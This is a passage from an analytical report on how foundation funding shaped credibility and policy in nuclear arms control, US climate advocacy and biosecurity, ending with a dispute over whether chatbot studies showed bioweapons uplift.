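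The policy results were mixed. Reagan never negotiated a freeze, and he won re-election easily in 1984. But in April 1982 he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he later signed a major arms treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit. Maar disagrees with other historians who credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar thinks that politicians weakened the freeze resolution while claiming to support it, and that Reagan's 1983 plan for missile defence took away the campaign's momentum.

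### The study behind the Nunn-Lugar programme

Foundations had a clearer effect on policy as the Soviet Union collapsed. In late 1991 Congress created a programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that used American defence funds to help secure and destroy Soviet nuclear weapons. By 2009 it had helped eliminate more than 7,500 warheads.

Two foundations had supported the researchers involved for most of a decade. The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation followed in 1984 to encourage independent research in an underfunded field, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. MacArthur lists $1.95 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, among its early grants. In 1989 it gave Brookings another $5 million over five years. Brookings then worked with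 teams at Harvard and Stanford on what they called cooperative security, in which former enemies would reduce nuclear dangers together.

*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review for Open Philanthropy, describes how Nunn met Gorbachev after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 and came home worried about who would control the Soviet arsenal. Nunn was a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed an aid package for weapons security, humanitarian relief and housing for retired Soviet officers. Many in Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy, and the White House gave it little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in November.

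Six days later, on 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought three of the researchers to meet Nunn and Lugar, a Republican. Ashton Carter of Harvard presented a new study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which described how control of the weapons might break down. He then stayed to draft a bill with the senators' aides. Two days later, he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators from both parties. The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8 within the week. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had experienced.

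The study helped senators of both parties because it met a need they already had. Nunn had been arguing for months that the arsenal was in danger, and the study gave him technical detail to support that argument. It also presented the spending as protection for Americans, which conservatives could defend more easily than aid to Moscow. The timing helped too, because Congress had only a few days left before its recess. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the study was salient as well as credible.

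The senators also had Soviet sources. A Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy who was visiting Washington spoke to Lugar about the problems of storing and destroying the weapons, and two researchers from Moscow's Institute for the USA and Canada briefed senators. Nine years earlier, Barron had called that institute a Soviet front and claimed that a third of its staff were KGB officers. By 1991 senators were willing to listen to its researchers, presumably because they were admitting a Soviet weakness against their own side's interest. But the institute belonged to a research consortium that Carnegie supported, so its agreement with Carter was less independent than it looked.

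The study's effect is hard to judge. Between the failed proposal and the successful one, Nunn gained a Republican partner, dropped some of the least popular spending and heard more from Soviet visitors. Carter and William Perry, the Stanford researcher at the first meeting, later wrote that some senators had bargained over their support for unrelated reasons. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without the foundations, but almost certainly not as quickly. Much of his evidence comes from Carnegie or people it funded, who had reason to remember their part as important. A Carnegie grant officer made a similar claim to Open Philanthropy (2014), crediting research paid for by MacArthur, Carnegie and Ford.

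Carnegie had no known commercial stake in the result, but its grantees gained power. Perry became secretary of defence under President Bill Clinton, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the new programme. Even so, Soskis describes opposition to helping the Soviet Union, not to the foundations. The senators knew who was backing the study because Hamburg was in the room. Open backing from a foundation that both parties had dealt with for years may have helped the researchers. One person involved said Hamburg's personal relationships and the trust he had built were very important in connecting the researchers to the senators.

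### Ploughshares and the Iran deal

Funding became a much larger issue after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement divided Congress. Pro-Israel groups such as AIPAC lobbied hard against it, and Ploughshares paid for some of the campaign in its favor. Ploughshares gave $576,000 to J Street, a liberal Jewish lobbying group, to promote the deal. It also gave $100,000 to National Public Radio (NPR) for reporting on the deal and related subjects, according to Cortellessa's 2016 analysis for the *Times of Israel*, *Where Did Ploughshares Get Funds To Sell Iran Deal?*

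In September 2015, opponents in Congress failed to win enough support to block the Iran nuclear deal. Ploughshares then boasted in its annual report of the "absolutely critical role" that outside groups had played in the victory.

In a *New York Times Magazine* profile published in May 2016, Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Barack Obama, said the White House had "created an echo chamber" of experts and journalists who repeated what officials had given them to say. He named Ploughshares as one of the outside groups that had helped. The Associated Press then reported on Ploughshares' grants to NPR and others. Republicans said this proved that the White House had deceived the public.

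Joseph Cirincione, the president of Ploughshares, answered that foundations often pay for coverage of neglected subjects and that his grants had no influence on what NPR reported. He accused the deal's opponents of blaming "evil spin masters" for their own defeat. The grant alone does not show that NPR changed a story, but his defence did not address the problem Rhodes had described. As in the tobacco campaign, a legislator could have mistaken several sources with one funder for independent ones. Their agreement would have been even weaker evidence if officials had also supplied their arguments.

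Ploughshares named its own donors in its latest financial report, where Cortellessa found that MacArthur, the Hewlett Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund had each given more than $100,000 in 2015. But few radio listeners or legislators read a grantmaker's accounts. When a connection is disclosed only in an annual report, an opponent can find it later and present it as a discovery, which is more damaging than a plain statement at the time.

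The controversy came too late to affect the vote in Congress, so it is a poor test of whether the funding would have changed anyone's mind. President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, but he had opposed it long before, and there is no good reason to think the grants caused his decision. The controversy probably damaged arms control experts' reputation among Republicans, although nobody seems to have measured this. Ploughshares Fund continued to fund the field and publish its grants. Its *2020 Annual Report* (2020) lists each recipient, sum and purpose, including $170,000 to the Arms Control Association for research and for outreach to policymakers and the media.

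Carnegie and Ploughshares both supported experts who wanted Congress to act. Carnegie's grantees brought senators a study of a problem that worried both parties, while Ploughshares joined a partisan fight and paid for lobbying and news coverage as well as expertise. An official also described the Ploughshares arrangement in very damaging terms. The contrast suggests that how the money was used mattered more to credibility than the number of donors, since both efforts drew on many of the same foundations.

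### MacArthur's exit

In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would stop funding nuclear security after a final $30 million in grants. The grants would run through 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. MacArthur's departure made the field's dependence on a few foundations easier to see. An article on the Carnegie Corporation of New York's website had named MacArthur, Carnegie and Ploughshares as three key supporters of nuclear security, and MacArthur was also one of Ploughshares' donors.

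Estimates of what the field lost vary because they measure different things. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives the most useful figures. Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, and MacArthur gave about $15 million of it, or 32 percent. If no other donor gave more than MacArthur, the field's Herfindahl index was between 0.10 and 0.31, which is below the figure for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

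MacArthur's true share may have been higher. Ploughshares passes on roughly half of its income as grants. If a database counts both MacArthur's gift to Ploughshares and the grant that Ploughshares makes with it, it counts the same money twice, which inflates the total and makes MacArthur's share look smaller. All private donors give very little compared with US government nuclear spending, which Toma puts at $63.4 billion a year, but that money pays largely for the arsenal, and an analyst who wants to criticise the arsenal needs another source.

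Toma estimated in 2022 that losing a donor that gave $15 million a year would leave an annual gap of only $5 million, because a new funder, Longview Philanthropy, expected to give about $10 million a year. Total annual funding would fall from $47 million to $42 million, or by about 11 percent. Without Longview, it would fall to $32 million. The forecast depends on Longview giving as much as it planned and on the other foundations staying.

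Yet Toma also predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She has worked with the field's funders for years and was arguing for more money, so she had a reason to stress the danger. Her prediction sounds extreme for a fall of 11 percent, but both predictions could be right. A new donor may choose different grantees, and some groups had few major funders apart from MacArthur. MacArthur's grants were also large, flexible and spread over several years, which made it easier to keep specialists employed.

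Grantmaking expertise in the field also remains unusually concentrated. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, led Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking for more than a decade, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. His experience probably helped Longview find good grantees quickly, but an applicant he turned down at Carnegie may have to apply to him again at Longview, the field's newest funder. If that applicant had relied on MacArthur, its remaining choices may be to close or to take money from the weapons contractors and governments that already support many of the larger think tanks.

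## How did foundation money affect trust in climate advocacy?

Climate campaigners had an advantage over critics of nuclear arsenals because governments had paid for most of the science the campaigners relied on. A small group of US foundations paid for much of the advocacy. Their money influenced which policies the movement asked for, but there is little evidence that it made people trust the movement more or less. Opponents have attacked the funding since at least 2014, usually in support of positions they already held. The field lost an official endorsement in a dispute over a guide to climate science for federal judges, but opponents in that dispute said more about the authors' ties to lawsuits than about donors.

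### Public science and private advocacy

In the late 2000s the US government spent close to $2 billion a year on climate research. Governments also finance the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors are unpaid and whose summaries member governments must approve line by line. A legislator who distrusted every environmental foundation could therefore still accept that people were warming the planet.

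People could accept climate science without supporting a particular policy. In 2001 President George W. Bush asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's conclusions. The academy's panel largely agreed with them, and Bush cited its report in a speech. He still rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, because of its cost and because it exempted China and India.

Foundations concentrated on changing policy. Six of them (Hewlett, Packard, Doris Duke, Joyce, Oak and the Energy Foundation) sponsored *Design to Win* (2007), a strategy by California Environmental Associates. The consultants interviewed officials at 28 mostly American foundations. They estimated that philanthropy spent about $210 million a year on climate, compared with $3.2 billion on health, according to Global Energy Monitor's encyclopedia entry on the plan. The Philanthropy Roundtable describes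 a two-stage strategy of first blocking coal-fired power plants and then winning policies to cut energy use and emissions.

In 2008 the Hewlett Foundation committed $500 million to help create the ClimateWorks Foundation, a new grantmaker that would carry out the plan. Hewlett's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics* calls this the largest grant in the foundation's history. It was more than twice what the consultants thought all of philanthropy was spending on climate in a year. The Packard and McKnight foundations also joined, and Inside Philanthropy's *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* reports that Hewlett and Packard remained the main funders.

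The Chronicle of Philanthropy later counted $1.3 billion in income for ClimateWorks since 2008 and $940 million for the Energy Foundation. These totals overlap, because ClimateWorks has made grants to the Energy Foundation, and much of the money went overseas. They are too rough to calculate a Herfindahl index of US climate advocacy, but they show that two organisations with several donors in common handled a large part of the money.

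### The failure of cap-and-trade

The foundations' main goal in Washington was cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Senate leaders gave up on their version in July 2010 without holding a vote.

Critics often blamed the campaign's top-down approach and its neglect of the grassroots, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* (2020). The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in a 2013 report that environmental groups had bargained with companies and legislators in Washington but had too few organised supporters to pressure senators. That fits the pattern of channelling, since foundations tend to prefer experts to mass movements.

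However, a campaign can lack supporters even if nobody distrusts its donors. The bill came up during a deep recession, and its opponents attacked it mainly as a tax on energy. Skocpol also blamed much of the failure on the Republican Party's sharp turn against climate policy. Foundation money probably helped shape the campaign, but there is no good evidence that senators voted differently because of who paid for it.

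### What the foundations left out

Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher at Northeastern University, has made the most detailed case against the foundations' strategy. In *Climate Shift* (2011), he examined 1,246 grants, worth about $368 million, that nine foundations made between 2008 and 2010. He then studied the years after cap-and-trade failed, using 2,509 grants, worth about $557 million, that 19 large foundations made between 2011 and 2015.

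A quarter of the money in the second study went to promoting renewable energy and efficiency, and 27 percent went to communication, media and mobilisation, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent*. Carbon capture and energy research together received less than $2 million over the five years, or under 0.4 percent of the total. No grants supported nuclear energy, which was the country's largest source of carbon-free power. In *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change*, Gunther (2018) quotes Nisbet describing a "very strong, long-standing technology bias" among climate funders.

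Nisbet concluded that the foundations had narrowed the options under discussion. His figures are good evidence that the foundations funded a narrow range of options, but weaker evidence of their effect on anyone else. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* points out that a few other donors did support nuclear power. The federal government was also spending more than $700 million a year on nuclear energy research, so a foundation could reasonably have thought its money would do more good elsewhere. And in 2022 Congress passed a climate law that subsidised both nuclear plants and carbon capture, even though the foundations had neglected them.

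In *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Nisbet predicted that philanthropists would probably gain more power than national governments to define the climate agenda. He cited a 2018 pledge by 29 foundations to give $4 billion over five years. That averages $800 million a year, which is a lot for advocacy but small compared with government spending on energy.

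Nisbet's own research was funded by the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. This is a weak reason to doubt his count of the grants, which anyone can repeat, but his interpretation of them is harder to check. A sceptical reader might wonder whether a different funder would have chosen a scholar who was less troubled by the lack of grants for nuclear power.

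### Did the strategy deepen partisanship?

Nisbet also argued that the foundations made climate policy more partisan. They presented climate change as a pollution problem that required new limits on industry, which was an unattractive starting point for most Republicans. After 2010, some foundations funded campaigns against fossil fuel companies, which energised liberal activists but made it harder for conservatives to join in.

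Other researchers think party leaders mattered more. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys of Americans from 2002 to 2010 to track concern about climate change. Concern moved mainly with the economy and with what politicians did. It rose when Democrats in Congress called for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. New scientific findings had little effect.

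In 2016 the sociologist Justin Farrell published an analysis of two decades of writing by 164 organisations that opposed climate action or doubted the science. Those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising material, but companies may have chosen groups that already wrote that way. The same selection effect makes the foundations' influence hard to measure.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's study of news coverage gives Nisbet some support. They found that Republican voters became more sceptical after prominent Democrats spoke about climate change in the news. If foundations helped to make Democrats the public face of the issue, they may have contributed to this backlash even if voters had never heard of them. But Democrats had their own reasons to take up the issue, so the foundations' share of the blame is uncertain.

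Polls about belief in global warming cannot show whether foundation money affected trust in climate advocacy. Between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71 to 57 percent, with drops of 14 points among Republicans and 22 points among independents. Foundations were spending heavily on cap-and-trade in those months, but unemployment was also rising sharply and Barack Obama had just become president. Pew's question was also about warming rather than trust in campaigners, so someone who had come to trust them less might have given the same answer as before. To attribute any of the change to donors, a pollster would need to compare people who had learned about the funding with similar people who had not.

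In a 2016 Pew survey, more than half of conservative Republicans said that scientists' desire to advance their careers influenced climate research most of the time. Public funding evidently did not prevent suspicion about the scientists' motives.

### The "club of billionaires"

*The Chain of Environmental Command*, a July 2014 report by the Republican minority on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, claimed in its subtitle that a "club of billionaires" and their foundations controlled both the environmental movement and President Obama's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was then preparing limits on carbon emissions from power plants. The report accused wealthy donors of sending money to activists through public charities, and the EPA of working with those activists.

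One of their examples raised a fair question about disclosure. The Energy Foundation received 15 percent of its 2011 contributions from the Sea Change Foundation but did not list it as a partner, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The ‘Billionaire’s Club’ Behind the Green Movement*. Sea Change had taken money from a Bermuda company whose backers were unknown. Its founder, Nathaniel Simons, also invested in clean energy companies, so he is an interested donor under the definition used here. Hewlett and Packard had no comparable stake.

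But a list of grants does not prove the control that the subtitle claims. Similar tables could be made of the donors behind conservative institutes, and Truthout replied that groups across the political spectrum rely on foundations and that the accusers had oil and gas money themselves. Greenpeace also complained about missing context. These replies show that the accusers were inconsistent, but they do not explain why the Energy Foundation left a major donor off its list.

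Republicans in both chambers also investigated the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group they accused of drafting the power plant rule. The House Oversight Committee noted that the group had received $1,877,907 in EPA grants since January 2009, as well as large sums from wealthy donors. Neither the report nor the inquiry stopped the EPA, which completed the rule in August 2015. The Supreme Court suspended it six months later in a case about the agency's legal authority. As with the freeze, the accusation seems to have given opponents another argument without changing the minds of the officials in charge.

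### Foreign money and classes for judges

More recent inquiries have focused on foreign money and climate lawsuits. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing at which Republicans accused China of helping to pay for the lawsuits. He singled out Energy Foundation China, a San Francisco charity that had made grants to American climate groups. It was once part of the same organisation as the US Energy Foundation. Its chief executive used to work for a Chinese government climate centre, which helps explain the suspicion, but most of the donors it lists are Western foundations. To prove the accusation, Cruz would have needed to trace Chinese government money to the lawsuits, and the same kind of evidence was missing from Reagan's charge against the nuclear freeze campaign.

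The House inquiry began in August 2025 with the Environmental Law Institute, a Washington research group. Its Climate Judiciary Project says it has taught more than 2,000 judges about climate science and law. The project started in 2018 in coordination with the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' education and research agency. Dozens of cities and states are suing oil companies over climate damage, so the judges who attend may later hear such cases.

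In a letter to the center, the leaders of the House Judiciary Committee's inquiry (2026) complained that the institute had hidden the names of participating judges and had "not been transparent about the funding sources for these events". They added that judges must disclose attendance at some privately funded seminars but not at the center's own training. If private donors pay for a course that the center helps to run, the public may learn less about it than about an openly private seminar. In April the committee extended its questions to Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law.

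Reporters found some of the donors in other charities' tax filings. The Washington Free Beacon named the Freedom Together Foundation, and The Daily Signal's *PLAYING BOTH ENDS OF THE COURT?* reported that one funder supported both the institute and climate litigators. The institute answered that its project does not take part in litigation, coordinate with the parties or tell judges how to rule. A shared donor gives a defendant a reason to ask for the donor list, though it does not prove coordination. The institute could have avoided some of this scrutiny by publishing the list.

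The critics had interests as well. The American Energy Institute, a think tank that favours fossil fuels, made one early attack. A public relations firm chaired by the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo edited and promoted the institute's report, according to EHN's *Leonard Leo’s group criticizes efforts to educate judges on climate issues*. In July 2026 another think tank, State Armor, alleged that the Environmental Law Institute was too close to organisations affiliated with the Chinese government (Lucas 2026, *‘Malign Influence Across All Levels of Government’*).

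### The missing chapter

The dispute spread to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center produces with the National Academies. Judges use it to decide which expert testimony to admit. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 with a new climate chapter of more than 90 pages by Jessica Wentz, a legal scholar associated with the Sabin Center, and Radley Horton, a Columbia climate scientist.

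On 29 January 2026 the West Virginia Attorney General (2026) and 26 Republican colleagues asked the center to withdraw the chapter. They objected to the authors' support for climate lawsuits, the absence of dissenting experts and the treatment of questions that courts had yet to decide. They raised funding only in a footnote, where they complained that the chapter criticised research paid for by fossil fuel interests but showed no similar scepticism about donors who fund research to help plaintiffs. Another footnote quoted a critic who dismissed the IPCC as a creature of governments that expect to gain politically from regulation.

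The center removed the chapter on 6 February. Its director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, announced this in a one-sentence letter, and the center declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide*, written by the chapter's authors, says they received no further explanation. The center did not cite funding or any other reason for the removal. Later that month Rosenberg confirmed that future printed copies would also omit the chapter, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Federal Judicial Center Confirms Climate Chapter Removal, Responds to West Virginia-Led Coalition*.

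The next letter put more emphasis on donors. On 19 February the Montana Department of Justice (2026) and officials from 20 other states urged the National Academies to take the chapter down from their website as well. They noted that the Academies were soliciting donations for a climate initiative and had once received millions from drug companies before taking a position that suited the industry. "Donor money would only amplify the many bias issues", they wrote. They did not say that any donor had paid for the chapter. They also complained that the federal government was the Academies' largest source of income, at more than $200 million.

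At first the Academies kept the chapter online. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the review it had received from judges and scientists, according to Eos. In May House Republicans asked the administration to consider cutting off the Academies' federal funding, and in July President Trump ordered officials to look into it. On 7 August the Academies took the chapter down while they reviewed how they had produced it. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports their statement that the review was "not about the validity of climate science". Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* also quotes the Academies' explanation that the questions were about process.

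The timing suggests that the threat mattered, although the Academies did not say so. Public money had helped protect the evidence against smoking from complaints about donors, but here it gave the government a way to pressure an institution that could not easily replace its largest funder.

In September 2026 House investigators released emails about the chapter's origins, which gave the critics better evidence for their complaint about lawsuits. In *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, Pielke (2026) reports that the Academies had first invited Michael Burger, who directs the Sabin Center and works with a law firm suing oil companies. The Federal Judicial Center told him in 2023 not to be an author because of his role in the litigation, but he continued to help, in his words, "behind the scenes".

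Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of this kind of research, calls Burger a ghost author. By his count, the sections on linking extreme weather to climate change took more than 40 percent of their text from a 2020 article by Burger, Wentz and Horton. Wentz and Horton were the chapter's named authors, and a footnote acknowledged the article, so the copying alone does not prove ghostwriting. Burger's continued involvement is harder to defend. Wentz told ProPublica that she had never been a witness or counsel in climate litigation and that the big lawsuits do not dispute the basic science of warming. Her response defends most of the chapter well, but it is less convincing for the passages on who caused which damage, the most contested issue in the lawsuits.

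Burger would have had a conflict even if no foundation had given Columbia money. In *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual*, the lawyer Schachtman argues that a person's commitments can create stronger conflicts than profit does. The manual's committee knew about Burger's conflict because he had raised it himself, and a check of the authors' donors would have missed it.

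Officials divided along party lines. In June, a coalition of 23 attorneys general opposed the removal, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Letter to Federal Judicial Center* (2026). The House committee scheduled a hearing titled *A Climate of Bias* for 19 November.

### Donors on the other side

Opponents of climate policy have relied on foundations too. In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle traced the income of 91 US think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups that opposed limits on emissions or questioned the science. They received $558 million in grants from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010, and their total income averaged about $900 million a year. Many of the groups also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects, though some newspapers reported that they had spent all of this income on climate.

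Brulle's $558 million for the opponents works out to about $70 million a year, and the $557 million in climate and energy grants in Nisbet's second study to about $111 million a year. But Brulle counted all foundation grants to groups that also worked on other issues, while Nisbet counted only grants for climate and energy. Neither total included corporate lobbying. In a 2018 study of lobbying in Congress, Brulle found that fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport firms had outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by roughly ten to one.

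Public exposure of the funding seems to have affected donors more than the audience. In 2008, ExxonMobil promised to stop funding several groups that disputed climate science, after years of criticism that included a letter from the Royal Society, Britain's science academy. Brulle found that traceable grants from ExxonMobil and from foundations linked to the Koch family, owners of a large oil and chemicals business, fell after 2007. Over the same period, the share of foundation money rose from about 3 percent to almost a quarter for Donors Trust and a sister fund, which do not name their contributors. Brulle could not show that the same donors had moved their money, but if they had, public exposure made their funding harder to trace.

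Nobody seems to have measured whether legislators trusted these groups less once they knew who paid for them. The experiments on disclosure suggest that some readers would trust them less, especially where a company had a stake in the result. But officials who agreed with the groups kept working with them. During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump chose Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute to lead his EPA transition team, about a decade after the institute's funding from ExxonMobil became public knowledge.

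## What happened when one donor became central to biosecurity?

Biosecurity does not seem to have lost much trust in Washington by relying on one main donor. Presidents of both parties adopted a policy on DNA orders that donor-funded groups had promoted. Congress also passed a pandemic law weeks after FTX collapsed, though the company's founder had been the field's most conspicuous new donor. Shared funding caused more trouble in a dispute over AI and biological weapons, because the critics had also found a serious flaw in the research.

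### From Sloan to Open Philanthropy

Biosecurity means protecting people from dangerous diseases, whether these arise naturally, escape from a laboratory or come from an attack. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York philanthropy, began funding it in 2000, the year before letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The foundation spent $44.1 million before ending the programme in 2010. It paid for public preparedness campaigns, police training through Interpol, a National Academies report on the misuse of biotechnology, and a research centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

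In its history of the programme, the Sloan Foundation credits it with drawing so much attention to biological threats that US biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000 percent in a decade. The anthrax letters are a more obvious cause. Sloan's programme director, Paula Olsiewski, likewise said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that attacks push politicians to act and that the pressure fades when years pass without one. Sloan's contribution was probably to have specialists ready when officials suddenly wanted them.

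Sloan spent about $4 million a year on biosecurity, while federal biodefence spending after the attacks ran to several billion. Governments bought the vaccines and built the laboratories, and foundations paid people to think about policy.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on biological as well as nuclear dangers, joined the field in 2001. The media owner Ted Turner founded it with Sam Nunn, the former senator behind the Nunn-Lugar programme. But few large foundations stayed in the field. Olsiewski told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that Carnegie and MacArthur had also funded biosecurity and left.

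Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell and filled the gap. In January 2017 it gave the Johns Hopkins centre $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant at the time, according to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017). It added $20.2 million in 2019 and another $10 million later. Before adjusting for inflation, these three grants to one centre total more than Sloan spent on the whole field in a decade. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* puts the grantmaker's total for the field at more than $260 million. That is very large for a private donor, but less than 1 percent of the $30 billion President Joe Biden proposed for pandemic prevention in 2021.

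The Johns Hopkins grants paid for both research and advocacy. The 2019 grant was partly for "communications and advocacy capacity", and the centre had said in *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017) that it would use the earlier funding partly to raise policymakers' awareness. So doubts about the advocacy could easily have spread to the research. But both sides announced the grants, and Open Philanthropy had no known commercial stake in pandemic policy.

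### How DNA screening reached the White House

Screening of DNA orders is one of the clearer cases of policymakers taking up donor-funded work. Researchers can order custom-made DNA by mail, and a seller that screens checks whether each order contains dangerous material and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

Sloan paid for early projects on the problem and supplied information to the public and to academics, but it did no lobbying. Olsiewski, who had run the programme, said that the US government developed its guidance on DNA sales partly because of these projects. She had reason to think well of the programme, so her account supports little more credit than that. The guidance, which the health department issued in 2010, was voluntary. Several large manufacturers had already agreed to screen their orders, which reduced resistance to the idea.

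NTI, which Open Philanthropy also supported, later worked on common international standards for screening. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes what followed. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order before the requirement took effect and then issued his own. Trump's order would have extended screening to researchers without federal money, but his administration missed its deadline for writing the rules. In February 2026, when the law still did not require anyone to screen, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require it.

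The policy therefore had bipartisan support but almost no legal force. Trump's order is good evidence that the idea's association with a Democratic president and a few foundations had not discredited it. It is weaker evidence of trust in the donors' grantees, because an official can favor checking DNA orders without trusting any particular think tank.

### Bankman-Fried's campaign

For a short time the field had a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had made a fortune from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. His brother Gabe, a former junior aide in Congress, started the group Guarding Against Pandemics with Sam's money.

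The group asked Congress for $30 billion, a sum that Fortune (2022) traces to Biden's American Jobs Plan rather than to a donor. According to The American Prospect, one aim was to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak, which for Covid-19 would have meant May 2020. InfluenceWatch, a conservative project that tracks donors, reports that the group advertised in the home states of Senators Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, whose votes the Democrats needed. The group also hired 26 lobbyists and spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2022.

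Congress never approved anything close to $30 billion. Manchin rejected the larger spending bill in December 2021, and the smaller law that replaced it in August 2022 left out the pandemic money. A year of well-funded lobbying did not make up for the lack of voter demand.

The brothers also tried to elect sympathetic candidates. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* reports that Guarding Against Pandemics endorsed candidates from both parties, and a separate political committee, Protect Our Future, then campaigned for some of the Democrats. In the best-known race, the committee spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a newcomer who had made pandemic prevention his main issue. He lost the Democratic primary for an Oregon seat in May 2022.

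Opponents suspected that Bankman-Fried's support for biosecurity was really about cryptocurrency. He had no obvious stake in vaccine budgets, but he was testifying to Congress about crypto regulation during the same period, and legislators' goodwill was valuable to his exchange. Checking whether a donor gains from the policy he is promoting would have missed this, because a donation to one cause can buy access that is useful for another.

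### Lost money and lost trust

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Bankman-Fried's funding stopped at once. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Guarding Against Pandemics, whose principal funder was Bankman-Fried according to InfluenceWatch, lost most of its support. The staff of FTX's charitable fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. The newsroom ProPublica had received about a third of a $5 million grant for pandemic reporting. It never got the rest, and it said it would return what it had.

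There is much less evidence of lost trust. The scandal cannot explain the failure of the $30 billion request, because Congress had dropped it months earlier. In December 2022, about six weeks after the bankruptcy, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. Biden's order on DNA screening followed within a year. The 2022 act is an imperfect test, since senators from both parties had begun writing it well before the collapse and it cost far less than $30 billion. Still, legislators could easily have dropped the bill if they had come to associate pandemic prevention with the fraud.

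Bankman-Fried's fraud had no bearing on whether a vaccine could be ready in 100 days, but nobody seems to have measured whether it made officials warier of groups linked to effective altruism. Many politicians gave away his donations, which shows only that they did not want to be associated with his money. It is clearer that the loss of FTX made the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

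### The dispute over chatbots and biological weapons

In 2023 several groups warned that chatbots might help people without scientific training make biological weapons. Some proposed restricting the release of powerful models that anyone can download and modify. A pseudonymous essay published that year, *Propaganda or Science*, attacked their evidence.

The essayist checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Many led back to one experiment in which students had questioned chatbots about pandemics. The experiment had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it could not show that chatbots made the task easier. A newer paper from some of the same researchers had the same flaw.

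According to the essay, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, the nonprofit where two of the experiment's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. It had also funded the author of another paper that the centre cited. Open Philanthropy's records confirm the SecureBio grant. The essayist suggested that the donor may have sincerely wanted to know the answer and the researchers carelessly left out the comparison. Alternatively, the donor may have wanted papers just good enough to cite in support of restrictions it already favoured. The essayist allowed that the truth might be somewhere in between.

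The complaint about the missing comparison was much stronger than the one about funding. An experiment that would produce the same alarming result whether or not chatbots added to the danger is poor evidence no matter who pays for it. The funding complaint was harder to prove, and one of the essay's own examples counts against it. The essayist praised a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which argued that producing a weapon is a far bigger obstacle than learning how. Open Philanthropy had funded that institute too. But the essayist found no mention of the paper on the forums where people worried about AI discussed such risks, so a field may overlook one side of a question even when a donor funds both.

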